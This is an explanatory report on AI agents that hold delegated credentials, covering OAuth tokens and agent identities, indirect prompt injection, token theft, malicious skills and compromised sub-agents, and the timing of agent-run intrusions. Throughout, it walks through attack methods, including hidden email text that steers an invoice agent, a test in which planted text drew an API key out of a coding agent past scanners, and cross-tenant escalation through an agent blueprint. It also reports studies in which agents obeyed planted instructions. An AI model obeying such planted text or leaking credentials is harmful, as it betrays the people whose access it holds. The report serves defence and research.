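# AI agents with delegated credentials: how they are hijacked, how fast the damage is done, and how quickly it can be detected

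## What delegated credentials are and how agents hold them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a message or changing a file, and carries them out through other software. To work in a person's mailbox or a company's cloud account, the agent needs proof of permission that the service accepts. A delegated credential is any token, key or application account that lets an agent act with authority that a person or organisation has granted. Agents with such credentials already push code, publish packages and operate cloud resources for software developers, as Ganesan describes in *Agent Authenticator* (2026). Most of these credentials come from systems designed for people or for programs with fixed behaviour. An agent's behaviour is not fixed, because text it reads from strangers while working can change what it does next.

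### From consent to log entry

OAuth is the standard for granting an application limited access. Before it, a person who wanted an outside program to read her mail had to give it her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused. The program stored the password, typically in clear text, and could reach far more than it needed. The owner could shut out one program only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth instead gives the program its own credential. The standard separates the resource owner (the person), the client (the program), the authorization server, which issues tokens, and the resource server, which holds the data.

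An accounts employee at a firm that uses Microsoft's cloud wants an agent to read her email and file the invoices. When she connects her mailbox, the agent sends her browser to Microsoft's sign-in service. She signs in there, so the agent never handles her password. A consent screen then lists the permissions the agent is requesting: to read, move and delete her mail, to send mail in her name, and to write to her files. (In some firms, an administrator decides whether to consent.) This list is the scope, the set of operations and data that the credential will permit. The scope does not specify a purpose, so permission to read her mail covers salary letters and password-reset messages as well as invoices, and permission to send, which the agent uses to acknowledge invoices, lets it email anybody.

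When the employee accepts, the sign-in service sends her browser back to the agent with a one-time code. The agent's server exchanges that code, together with a secret of its own, for tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives a sample reply with four fields: an access token, its type ("Bearer"), a lifetime of 3,600 seconds and a refresh token. The access token is a time-limited pass that the mail service accepts as proof of permission. The refresh token lasts longer and lets the agent obtain new access tokens without asking the employee again.

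To fetch the morning's messages, the agent sends an ordinary web request with a header containing "Authorization: Bearer" followed by the token. The mail service validates the token and returns the messages. It rejects an expired token with the error "invalid_token", and a request that needs more than the scope allows with "insufficient_scope". The agent picks out the invoice and saves it with a second request of the same form. When the access token expires, the agent sends the refresh token to the authorization server, never to the mail service, and receives a new access token without the employee needing to be present.

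Pairing short-lived access tokens with long-lived authorizations addresses an older problem. Under the first version of OAuth, according to *Short-lived tokens with Long-lived authorizations*, access tokens could last a year or indefinitely, and providers could find it hard to make their systems reject them after a user removed an app. Microsoft's access tokens now last 60 to 90 minutes by default, 75 on average, if *Lifetime Validation Expired*, a forum post that quotes the company's documentation, is correct. Microsoft's *Configurable token lifetimes* allows up to 28 hours for clients that support continuous access evaluation, a mechanism for ending access mid-session. Under its *Token Lifetime Policy*, the UK Ministry of Justice refuses requests for tokens that last longer than the standard hour, on the grounds that it could not cut off a thief who held an eight-hour token until the token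 expired.

Refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most applications, according to Microsoft's *Refresh tokens*. Each use returns a new token, so an agent that runs every day need never reach the limit. The old token stays valid after the agent receives the new one.

Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach mail, files and directory data in Microsoft's cloud, also records each of the agent's requests in an activity log. The columns Microsoft lists include the application, user, scopes, roles, IP address, request URL and the time the token was issued. For the invoice agent, the user column would hold the employee's identifier and the application column the agent's, while the scopes column would be filled and the roles column empty. Splunk, which makes log-analysis software, has published a sample entry with this pattern, though for a directory query rather than a mail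 request. WithSecure's *Basic Logging and Attack Detection in Microsoft Graph* points out that an investigator can use the application column to compare a request with that application's normal behaviour. The log has no column for the email the agent had just read or the instruction it was following. An entry for opening an invoice differs from one for opening a confidential contract in little more than the request URL.

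### The forms in which agents hold access

The employee's agent holds a user's delegated token, but many agents hold other kinds of credentials. The differences matter most after an incident, when someone has to find out who acted and stop them.

| Form of access | Who appears in the log | How long it lasts | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's delegated token | The user, with the agent's application identifier alongside | About an hour for the access token; 90 days, renewable, for the refresh token | The user or an administrator |
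| The agent's own service principal | The agent, as an application; no user | About an hour per token; the underlying permission has no end date unless someone sets one | An administrator |
| Static API key | The account that owns the key | Often until someone deletes or replaces it | Whoever controls that account at the issuing service |
| Credentials on a developer's machine | Usually the developer | Varies with each key or token | The developer or an administrator, separately at each service |

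According to Microsoft's table of revoking events, changing a user's password does not revoke the refresh token of an agent that runs on a server and keeps its own secret. If the user grows suspicious, she or an administrator has to revoke the agent's tokens explicitly.

A service principal is the account an application uses to sign in to Microsoft's cloud. The application presents its own credential to the authorization server and receives a token directly, which Hardt calls the client credentials grant. No employee sees a consent screen when the agent starts work, because someone arranged the permission beforehand. Microsoft defines an agent identity as a special service principal with no credentials of its own. A template called a blueprint holds the credentials and obtains tokens for every agent identity made from it. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026)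 concludes that a compromise of one blueprint may affect all its agents. Microsoft allows outside platforms that use application permissions up to 250 agent identities per blueprint, and exempts its own platforms from this limit. According to Microsoft, administrators can block agent identities by policy, and the block applies when an agent next requests a token.

*Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, by Graeber, shows the raw log records left by such an agent in a scenario from May 2026. The agent identity added a new secret to a blueprint it did not belong to. In the Graph log, the user and scopes columns were empty and the roles column held the permission that allowed this, whereas a delegated token would show the reverse pattern. Only the sign-in log identified the agent correctly. The audit log labelled it "notAgentic", which Microsoft says means a standard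 application, user or service principal, so an investigator who trusted the label would have ruled out an agent. Graeber attributes the wrong label to the product still being in preview. An agent can also have its own user account, in which case it appears in the logs as a user.

A static API key is a string that a service issues once and keeps accepting, often with no expiry date. It remains the usual choice in agent tooling. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools: 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth. The consent process that the accounts employee went through is therefore the exception in that sample. When several agents share a key, the log doesn't show which of them acted, and sharing seems to be common. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) cite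 figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. An opinion column in SC Media describes the typical result as an administrator account whose token is rotated only when someone remembers to do it.

A developer may never explicitly delegate credentials to a coding agent. An agent started in the developer's terminal inherits access to the credentials stored there, such as an SSH key for logging in to servers, a GitHub token, a cloud profile, or a publishing token in a configuration file. The services that accept these credentials attribute the agent's actions to the developer.

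### Why a valid credential says nothing about intent

Nearly all of these are bearer credentials. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in any way that any other party in possession can. The holder does not have to prove anything further, such as control of a cryptographic key. The mail service checks whether the token is genuine but does not check how the holder got it, so an attacker's copy works as well as the original. Copies are easy to find. Ganesan cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, 2,117 of them still valid. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* addresses copying by tying a token to a key that the client must show it holds.

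Tying the token to its client does not stop a legitimate client from misusing it. When the invoice agent asks for a message, the mail service can verify that the token is genuine, unexpired and scoped to cover the request, but a request prompted by a hostile email would pass the same checks. This gap between permission and intent mattered less with conventional software, because a program used its mail token as its programmers had specified. Otsuka and colleagues observe that an agent can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that verifies what the agent is cannot guarantee how it will behave.

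### The confused deputy

Security engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, SYSX, so the operators had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

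Hardy finds no single faulty line of code. The compiler could not refuse all file names in other directories, since customers had good reasons to use them. A check for the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the operators added the licence. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its invoker and its licence, and could not specify which it was using for a given act. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise its use. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but could not give it one for the billing file because he had none.

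The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, where a program needs only to name an object and an operation, and the system grants the request because of which program made it or who started that program. A coding agent in a developer's terminal has the same kind of authority. When it runs a command to publish code, the command uses the stored key even though no one chose that key for that purpose.

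The invoice agent could become a confused deputy, because it holds the employee's authority and reads text from anyone who can email her. It is riskier than the compiler in one respect. The Tymshare customer could redirect a single operation to the wrong file, but a stranger's text may lead the agent to perform a different operation, anywhere within its scope. Capabilities would limit the agent to the objects it was given, but an agent whose task is to read the whole mailbox needs access to all of it.

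### Four kinds of failure

The same access can go wrong in four ways, and reports of incidents often run them together.

An agent is hijacked when hostile content or a compromised component causes a legitimate agent to act outside its task while its credentials stay valid. For example, an invoice agent obeys hidden text in a supplier's email and forwards every message that mentions bank details. With a stolen credential, the attacker acts without the agent. A thief might copy the refresh token and the secret needed to use it from the agent's server, then read the mailbox from his own computer. In an agent-run intrusion, the attacker's own AI agents choose and carry out many of the steps. They might try a batch of stolen tokens, find the one that opens the mailbox, and go on from there to the firm's file store. An agent may also exceed its task with no attacker present, as when an agent told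 to clear the backlog of invoices deletes the messages it cannot classify.

The signs a firm can notice differ in each case. A hijacked agent sends requests from its usual server under its usual application identifier, while a thief using stolen credentials may connect from a new network address. An intrusion run by an agent is distinguished by its speed. Most published timings come from intrusions of this kind, so they are poor evidence of how long a hijacked mail agent could go unnoticed. When an agent exceeds its task without being hijacked, a search for hostile content will find none.

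There are real examples of the first two. Ganesan describes a hijacking in 2025, in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. A single token gave the agent access to every repository the user could reach. In the "s1ngularity" attack of the same year, malicious versions of Nx, a software package, stole 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developer machines. The malicious code also ran the AI agents already installed on those machines to search for secrets.

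## How an agent's access is turned against its owner

An attacker who wants what an agent can reach may work on the text it reads, the credential it holds or the other software it depends on. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, sort the possible attacks into four threats:

- Confused deputy: planted content steers an agent into using its legitimate authority for the attacker's purpose.
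- Token theft and replay: the attacker copies a bearer credential and uses it from somewhere else.
- Privilege escalation through injection: planted content leads the agent to obtain or use permissions that its task does not need.
- Compromised sub-agent: an attacker takes over a helper agent, or one of its tools, that holds more authority than its share of the work requires.

The researchers assume that an attacker may control everything the language model outputs, and they count a system as secure only if it still keeps the agent within its delegated authority. To test ordinary practice, they built a system in which one broad credential passes unchanged from the main agent to its helpers and tools, and the model itself decides whether an action is allowed. All four attacks succeeded, which was close to inevitable because nothing in the system could have stopped them.

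Dantuluri and Sundi's look at real software is more informative. The default settings of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, prevented none of the four, though the toolkits are not presented as authorization systems and leave authorization to the developer. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol offer slightly more protection against replay, because each token specifies the server it is meant for and other servers should reject it. The researchers ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read the protocol's specification. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product that enforces limits of this kind.

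The list doesn't cover an intruder who already controls the victim's computer. That intruder can type instructions directly to the agent installed there, as the user would, without planting anything.

### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls only a piece of text. The attack works because the program that runs the invoice agent joins the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request and the body of each fetched email into one sequence. Labels mark where each part begins, but they are part of the same sequence, and the model processes all of it in the same way to predict what comes next. Training makes the model more likely to follow the employee than the email, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will.

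Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers dealt with it by sending commands and values separately, so that the database never runs a value as a command. Language models have no separate channel for commands. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) traces prompt injection to this missing distinction between trusted instructions and hostile content. The program also couldn't just remove everything that reads like a request, because genuine supplier emails are full of requests and the agent's job is to act on some of them.

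Suppose a supplier's email contains a paragraph in white text on a white background. It says that the finance department needs a copy of every message mentioning bank details, and gives an address. The agent fetches the email, and the program adds its text to the model's input. The model then outputs a search for "bank details" and a series of commands to forward the results. The program sends each command with the employee's access token to the mail service, which accepts it because the token's scope covers reading and sending. The attacker never sees the token, and the requests look like the rest of the day's invoice work in the activity log.

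The same email could instead tell the agent to ask for a wider scope or to use a tool unrelated to invoices. Dantuluri and Sundi would class either as escalation. The two threats are harder to tell apart when the original grant was broad, because an agent that can already read, delete and send everything in a mailbox has little further access to gain.

Li (2026), in *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, defines hijacking for agents on shared supercomputers, where researchers have begun to let agents diagnose failed jobs and repair software. Li counts an agent as hijacked when something it reads draws it away from the user's task, even if the account and the tools allow each step it takes. The attacker does not need to steal a credential, gain administrator rights or get past a file permission. In Li's example, a user who belongs to projects A and B asks an agent to find out why a job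 in project A failed. A poisoned log leads the agent to read project B's files or launch an unrelated job. Either action goes beyond the debugging task, but the operating system has no record of that task's limits and logs the action as permitted activity by the user.

An attacker can plant instructions for agents in several places on a supercomputer. A result file or README in shared storage can sit for weeks before a user's agent opens it. Error output is especially risky because an agent that repairs failed jobs has to read it and can usually run scheduler commands. If hijacked, it could use up a research group's computing allocation by repeatedly resubmitting jobs. A software tool's description can also mislead an agent before the tool has run. Li finds that none of the existing controls, which include authentication, file permissions and usage accounting, records whether an action came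 from the user's request or from planted text.

Li's position paper contains no measurements, and TaskBound, the benchmark it announces, was still in development in July 2026. Each TaskBound scenario will pair a user's task with an explicit policy for that task and an automatic check for violations, including silent changes to scientific parameters. Like AgentDojo, an earlier test suite with 97 tasks and 629 security cases in settings such as email and banking, TaskBound will score completed work and successful attacks together.

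In the follow-up, Li and colleagues built a monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with limits derived from its task. It detected all four classes of attack they implemented, with a median delay of under a second, and raised no false alarms on the legitimate workflows they tried. The task limits alone caught 75%, and patterns of known injections caught the rest. The team wrote both the attacks and the monitor, and the detection rate doesn't measure how often planted instructions work.

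### How often injection succeeds

The best evidence for that second quantity comes from tests in office and coding settings. The results vary widely with the model, the program around it, the attacker's skill and the number of attempts.

In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an automated attacker, itself a language model, succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.9% of cases on the first attempt and 7.3% within ten. The rates were 7.9% and 16.7% on tasks involving GitHub, and 0.3% and 2.5% on everyday personal tasks. If every attempt had an independent 2.9% chance, ten attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − 0.029)^10, or about 25%. The measured 7.3% is far lower, so some cases must be more vulnerable than others. A firm therefore cannot work out its risk from a one-attempt average without knowing whether its own agent's tasks are among the more vulnerable ones.

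The attacker in that test had trained on a sibling model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than Sol, because training against Sol cost too much. Its success rates against Terra were similar at first, at 1.9% on the first attempt and 6.1% within ten, but further training raised the ten-attempt rate to 45.0%. Sol is more robust than Terra and might hold out better, but its 7.3% seems to reflect a weak attack more than a limit on what an attacker could achieve.

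Three other tests cover different models. *Divide and Inject* (2026) splits the malicious instruction into fragments for the agent to reassemble, and its test models include the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. *INFUSE* (2026) compares models from several families, many of them small and cheap. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) tries 30 standard injection cases on two coding agents.

| Model | Source | What the rate counts | Attack success |
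|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *Climbing the Hill* | Success on the first attempt | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | *Climbing the Hill* | Success within 10 attempts | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | *Climbing the Hill* | Success within 10 attempts, attacker trained on this model | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | *Divide and Inject* | Share of cases in email | 37.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | *Divide and Inject* | Share of cases in GitHub | 7.4% |
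| GPT-5.4 in Codex | *AutoRedClaw* | Share of 30 cases | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | *AutoRedClaw* | Share of 30 cases | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | *INFUSE* | Share of attack runs | 41.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | *INFUSE* | Share of attack runs | 8.4% |

The number of attempts is fixed only in the rows for Sol and Terra, so the table is not a basis for ranking the models. Some of the samples are also small. The difference between the two coding agents is seven cases against five, and Luna's results are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests nine cases for each combination of setting and attack goal. No single ranking of the settings by safety fits both Luna and Sol either, because Luna did worst in email and followed no planted instruction in Slack, while Sol did worst in GitHub. For *INFUSE* as a whole, a language model judge counted 19.6% of attack runs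 as successful, and an automatic check counted 15.4%.

A low attack success rate can come at the expense of the agent's work. In *INFUSE*, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 75.0% of its tasks without an attack and 52.6% under attack. In *AutoRedClaw*, Claude Code resisted attacks slightly better than Codex but completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks under attack, compared with 70.0% for Codex. The program that runs the model also affects how many tasks it completes. In *EvoRiskBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 completed 73.33% of its tasks under injection in Claude Code and 26.89% in Codex. Most harm scores in that benchmark were in the range for attacks that failed or only partly worked, but the scores are averages, which can hide a few severe cases.

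*APEX-Harm* (2026) describes individual failures by models with low overall failure rates. Claude Opus 5 found a note in a workspace with a request to save its answer in a shared folder, treated the note as part of the assignment and wrote the file. In another case, a script supplied by the attacker returned an error message with a request for the identifier of an email containing a one-time passcode. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra searched the mailbox for the email and passed its identifier to the script. Both models completed most of their assigned work, with a task score of 0.833, so the user would have seen a plausible result.

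Tests that developers commission for their own models have the same difficulty with comparison. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents at work and replayed each one on the new model from the point where an outsider could have inserted text. An attack counted as successful if the model carried out the attacker's aim in its next turn. Gray Swan had trained its attacking agent against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing models. As the jump on Terra shows, results from an attacker trained against one model may be a poor guide to how well another model would resist an attacker trained against it. A real attacker also has no fixed limit on attempts, since anyone who can write to the invoice agent can try again with different wording.

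### From a planted comment to a stolen key

The effects of an injection can outlast the session in which it occurs. In a laboratory test, Microsoft (2026) used one to make an agent disclose a credential that would keep working after the agent had stopped.

The test concerned the version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. When something happens in a repository, such as a stranger opening an issue, GitHub Actions starts a temporary machine, called a runner, to carry out a prepared job. Many projects now have an agent read the issue and label it, answer it or propose a change. The runner often holds the job's secrets in environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. For Claude Code, these include the key to the account that pays for its use of the model.

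Anthropic had foreseen part of the danger and ran the agent's shell commands in an isolated process with the secrets removed. This protection turned on automatically for jobs that outsiders could trigger. But the agent's file-reading tool ran in the main process, which still had the secrets in its environment variables. Linux makes those variables readable as a file, so the agent could get the key by opening that file.

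Microsoft's researchers set up a workflow that users without write access could trigger, and planted an instruction like one an outsider could leave in an issue or comment. They presented the task as a compliance review and asked for the key in slightly altered form. The alteration got the key past two safeguards: the model's tendency not to print recognisable credentials, and GitHub's scanner, which redacts known key formats. The agent opened the file and included the key in its output. Depending on how a project had configured its workflow, an attacker could have collected the key from a public comment, from the job's log or through a web request. Anyone holding the key could have run up charges and used anything else it gave access to. Other credentials on the runner may have been exposed in the same way.

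The attack thus began as a confused deputy problem and ended as token theft. The evidence would have been split between the job's own log, which showed a permitted tool reading a file, and Anthropic's records, where any later misuse of the key would have appeared as activity by the project's account. The key stays valid after the job ends and the runner disappears, until someone revokes it.

Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026. Anthropic fixed it on 5 May, in version 2.1.128, by making the file-reading tool refuse to read a set of sensitive system files, so an attacker can no longer use the tool to get the key. The agent still reads text from strangers, so a project that gives it other secrets or powerful tools remains exposed to injection.

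Microsoft ran this test after seeing real injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. Some attackers had put their instructions in HTML comments, which browsers don't display but models read. In one copy of a well-known documentation project, a request disguised as a new diagnostic feature led the agent to add an invisible image tag to a particular page. Had a maintainer accepted the change, the page would have sent its visitors' session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft thinks the attacker was testing wording in the copy before a real attempt.

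### A credential copied and used elsewhere

When a thief uses a copied token, the agent keeps working, and the service receives a second stream of requests with the same identifiers, perhaps from an unfamiliar network address.

Criminals already steal tokens from the kind of machine Microsoft tested. Google's threat analysts describe a group, UNC6780, whose malware extracts them from the memory of GitHub Actions runners, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The group uses the tokens to publish altered software packages that pass automated trust checks. It also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals, so whoever misuses a credential may not have stolen it.

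Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a larger case. According to TecnoAndroid's summary, *Claude usato dagli hacker*, an attacker linked to the ShinyHunters group collected more than 2,100 sets of tokens for Microsoft's cloud from over 40 organisations. The attacker's own agents did almost all of the work, so this was an agent-run intrusion, and the victims may not have used any agents themselves.

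If a firm runs agents in Microsoft's cloud, an attacker may be able to create a new credential instead of copying an old one, by adding it to the blueprint that a group of agent identities shares. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) shows how far one added credential can reach. In its scenario, a parent company and its subsidiary each have their own tenant, which is an organisation's directory of users and applications. The parent publishes a blueprint for personnel agents. An administrator in the subsidiary consents to it and creates an agent that helps locked-out employees regain access to their accounts.

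The attacker starts with a compromised account in the parent company that has permission to manage agents. He adds his own secret to the blueprint. The parent has no agents made from that blueprint, so he looks for other tenants and finds the subsidiary's domain in a guest user's address. He presents the new secret to Microsoft's sign-in service for the subsidiary's tenant and receives a token for the blueprint there. He uses this token to list the agents made from the blueprint, then makes two further exchanges to obtain a token that lets him act as the account-recovery agent.

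That agent is allowed to read user records and issue temporary access passes, which let an employee sign in without a password or second factor. The attacker issues an eight-hour pass for an account named "globaladmin" and signs in with full control of the subsidiary. He never sends the agent a message or changes its instructions. The two companies' tenants need no relationship beyond the subsidiary's consent to the blueprint.

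Investigators would have trouble recognizing the attack because the final token carries the agent's own identifier and its normal permissions. The subsidiary's records would show an agent issuing a temporary pass, which is its normal job. The attacker added the secret in the parent's tenant, where the subsidiary's staff would not ordinarily look. Datadog Security Labs says conventional applications carry the same risk and compares the attack with those of the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. Agent blueprints make the risk worse because a single blueprint can be used for many agents with quite different permissions.

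### A compromised tool or sub-agent

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. An agent that processes invoices might give its mail token to a helper agent that converts currencies, because that is the simplest way to connect the two. Whoever controls the helper can then read the mailbox, even though converting currencies doesn't require mail access.

Dantuluri and Sundi measured this in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent that had received the main agent's credential could perform all 8,100. When each handover narrowed the authority to the delegated sub-task, it could perform 1.5 on average. The first figure follows from the set-up, since the main agent's credential already allowed every action. But when the full credential is passed on, the damage a compromised sub-agent can do grows with every system the firm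 connects, even if the sub-agent's own task stays the same.

Attackers may get in through a component that the user installed deliberately. Many agents accept skills, which are packages of written instructions and code that run with permissions the user has already granted to the agent. The security company Acronis identified more than 575 malicious skills for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers (Help Net Security, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, 2026). The skills posed as utilities and installed remote-control programs, cryptocurrency miners and software that steals passwords. UNC6780's malware similarly adds or changes files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use, where a developer is unlikely to notice the change.

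Users may not notice the effects either, because a hijacked agent can still complete their task, so no failure prompts them to check what it did. *SkillHarm* (2026) planted malicious payloads in skills and measured both whether the attack worked and whether the user's task succeeded. Across six agents, the user's task succeeded in 48.1% of the successful attacks with a fixed payload and in 37.9% of those with a payload that changed itself.

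When an agent calls a tool that the user installed for it, the log entry looks the same whether or not the tool is safe. Misuse is harder to trace when several agents are involved. Li describes a theft in which one agent writes a file, a second reads protected data and a third sends material to an approved model provider. Each step looks ordinary in that agent's log, and only someone who connects the logs would see the transfer.

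### An intruder using an agent already installed

In the 2025 attack on the Nx package, the malicious code ran the coding agents it found on developers' machines. Elastic, a security software company, has since documented intruders who did something similar by hand. Its report covers intrusions and research from April to September 2026, according to DQ Channels' *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*.

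Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in* describes two cases. In one, an attacker connected remotely to a Windows computer and used Claude Code, through its extension for a popular code editor, to prepare tools and open a concealed connection to an outside server. In the other, on a user's Mac, an attacker used the ChatGPT desktop application to run commands that read an internal document about the firm's infrastructure and then opened the user's saved passwords. In both cases the attacker had already gained access by other means, so neither establishes a flaw in either application or a breach at Anthropic or OpenAI.

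The intruder gains a capable tool that the victim's firm has already approved, along with any credentials the tool can reach. The agent's activity then "looks exactly like the employee who installed it", says Elastic's Mike Nichols. It is unclear how common this is. According to MeriTalk, CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report counts more than 90 organisations where attackers used malicious prompts in generative AI tools to produce commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency. That count may include prompts planted in documents as well as prompts typed by intruders, so it cannot be attributed to this route alone.

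Darktrace, another security company, took the idea further in a laboratory test described in Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026). The researchers assumed that an attacker had already compromised a developer's machine and found a Claude API key on it. Anthropic's platform lets agents keep notes between sessions in shared text files, and the researchers used these files to send jobs to the victim's copy of Claude Code. The attacker wrote each job in plain English, Claude Code carried it out, and the results came back through the same files. In nine jobs, the agent mapped a simulated company network, found a working account and uploaded a 1 GB file to Anthropic's servers, where the attacker could fetch it.

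All of the command traffic and the stolen file went to the address that Claude Code contacts whenever it is in use. Li and colleagues had argued that a hijacked agent could smuggle data out in its encrypted traffic to the model provider, which firms have to allow, and Darktrace's test showed that this works. Darktrace has not seen the technique in real attacks and says that it does not depend on a vulnerability. The technique works with a standard API key but not with an OAuth credential for the same platform, which cannot reach the shared notes.

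Records from a computer may not show whether an agent's activity was malicious. Elastic examined a Mac on which, on 23 July 2026, shell commands started by Claude Code sent a username and password to a temporary web address, made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed a background program to keep the connection open. The session had run with the agent's permission prompts switched off. These actions are equally consistent with an intruder setting up lasting access and a developer who had the agent set up remote access to a private dashboard of advertising spending. Elastic's analysts kept the alerts at high severity, recorded both explanations and did not declare the activity malicious.

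## How quickly stolen or misused access is exploited

An intruder with a working credential still has to find out what it gives access to, reach something valuable, and steal or destroy it. In the autumn of 2026, Microsoft, Google, the FBI and the security company Barracuda published timings for some of these steps. None of the timings comes from a hijacked agent, and nearly all come from agent-run intrusions that relied on stolen machine credentials, such as application secrets and cloud keys.

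The numbers therefore don't apply well to the invoice agent. A hijacked agent needs no search or break-in, because it is already signed in to the mailbox. But it does nothing for the attacker until it opens the planted email, and it has only the tools its owner gave it. The harm might take seconds once it starts, but it might not start until the agent's next run, days later.

The published figures also measure different intervals. Some start when the attacker picks a target and others when a credential first works. Their end points range from the first stolen file to the last recorded action.

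### ARTEX

Many of the cases involve ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. ARTEX appeared on GitHub in July 2026, and according to *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, attackers were abusing it within weeks.

Cybersecurity360's *Artex* describes a program with no language model of its own. An operator connects one and types a goal in plain language. One agent breaks the goal into milestones that the program can check. A planner agent reads a stored map of the target's systems and of everything found so far, then assigns short tasks to worker agents. The workers have a command line and everyday tools for scanning networks and fetching web pages, and attackers add heavier tools such as password guessers. When a worker finds a new server or confirms a weakness, it adds the finding to the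 map, which triggers the planner again. Another agent documents each confirmed result.

None of the techniques is new. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that use the framework to speed up work they were already doing, such as scanning networks and attacking passwords. According to Welingelichte Kringen's *Hacken zonder vakkennis*, the FBI found that attackers mostly connect the framework to Chinese models such as DeepSeek, because these are cheap and capable and rarely refuse a job presented as a security test. The developer closed the public repository in October, but copies, derived versions and a commercial edition remain available.

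### Five minutes from a search to a vault

Microsoft published the best-known timing of such an attack on 5 November 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) reports that an attacker's agent searched public code on GitHub and found a client secret, the password an application uses to prove its identity. The agent used the secret to sign in to the victim's Microsoft cloud as a service principal. Five minutes after the search began, it was taking data from Azure Key Vault, where Microsoft's customers store passwords and encryption keys.

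The five minutes in this case run from the start of the search to the theft. The secret could have been on GitHub for an hour or for three years before that, so this timing cannot support Help Net Security's conclusion that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed. It does show that very little time may remain once an attacker's agent finds a usable secret. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) adds that the five minutes come from a single observed case and are not an average.

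During those five minutes, a batch of requests to the vault failed because the agent had specified the wrong API version, a label that identifies the request format for a cloud service. About 28 seconds later, the agent tried the correct version with the same secrets, and the requests succeeded. Help Net Security says no human helped. According to Infobae, Microsoft is more cautious, describing such sequences as consistent with adaptive problem-solving. That caution is reasonable because a conventional script can also try a list of versions until one works, so the victim's log could look much the same whether or not a model had read the error message.

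Reports disagree on whether the agent was running ARTEX. Help Net Security places the case in a campaign built on the framework, while Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributes it to agentic software in general. In its summary of *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026), the 5 November report, Microsoft names ARTEX as the framework attackers used to search GitHub for application secrets, but for the later steps it refers only to "agents operating on behalf of threat actors". Microsoft therefore ties ARTEX to the wider activity, but its link to the five-minute intrusion, though plausible, is weaker than many headlines imply.

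In a laboratory test, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, pointed a version of ARTEX with no dedicated secrets scanner at a simulated repository containing nine planted credentials. Some were in configuration files, others on side branches or in old versions of files. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine. It began looking within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt asked only for an assessment of the repository's security. It used everyday developer commands, and it recovered a cloud key that someone had added in one change and deleted in the next.

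The model then declined to use the credentials, so the test measured only discovery. One model's refusal provides limited protection when the operator can connect a different model.

### Storm-3168

In Microsoft's account, an attack by a group it calls Storm-3168 had a much slower phase and an extremely fast one. The attacker had the credentials of two service principals at the victim organisation. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*, the attacker used one of them for more than 300 successful discovery operations over about 15.5 hours, an average of one every three minutes. A person could keep up that pace for a while, but hardly for 15 hours without a pause.

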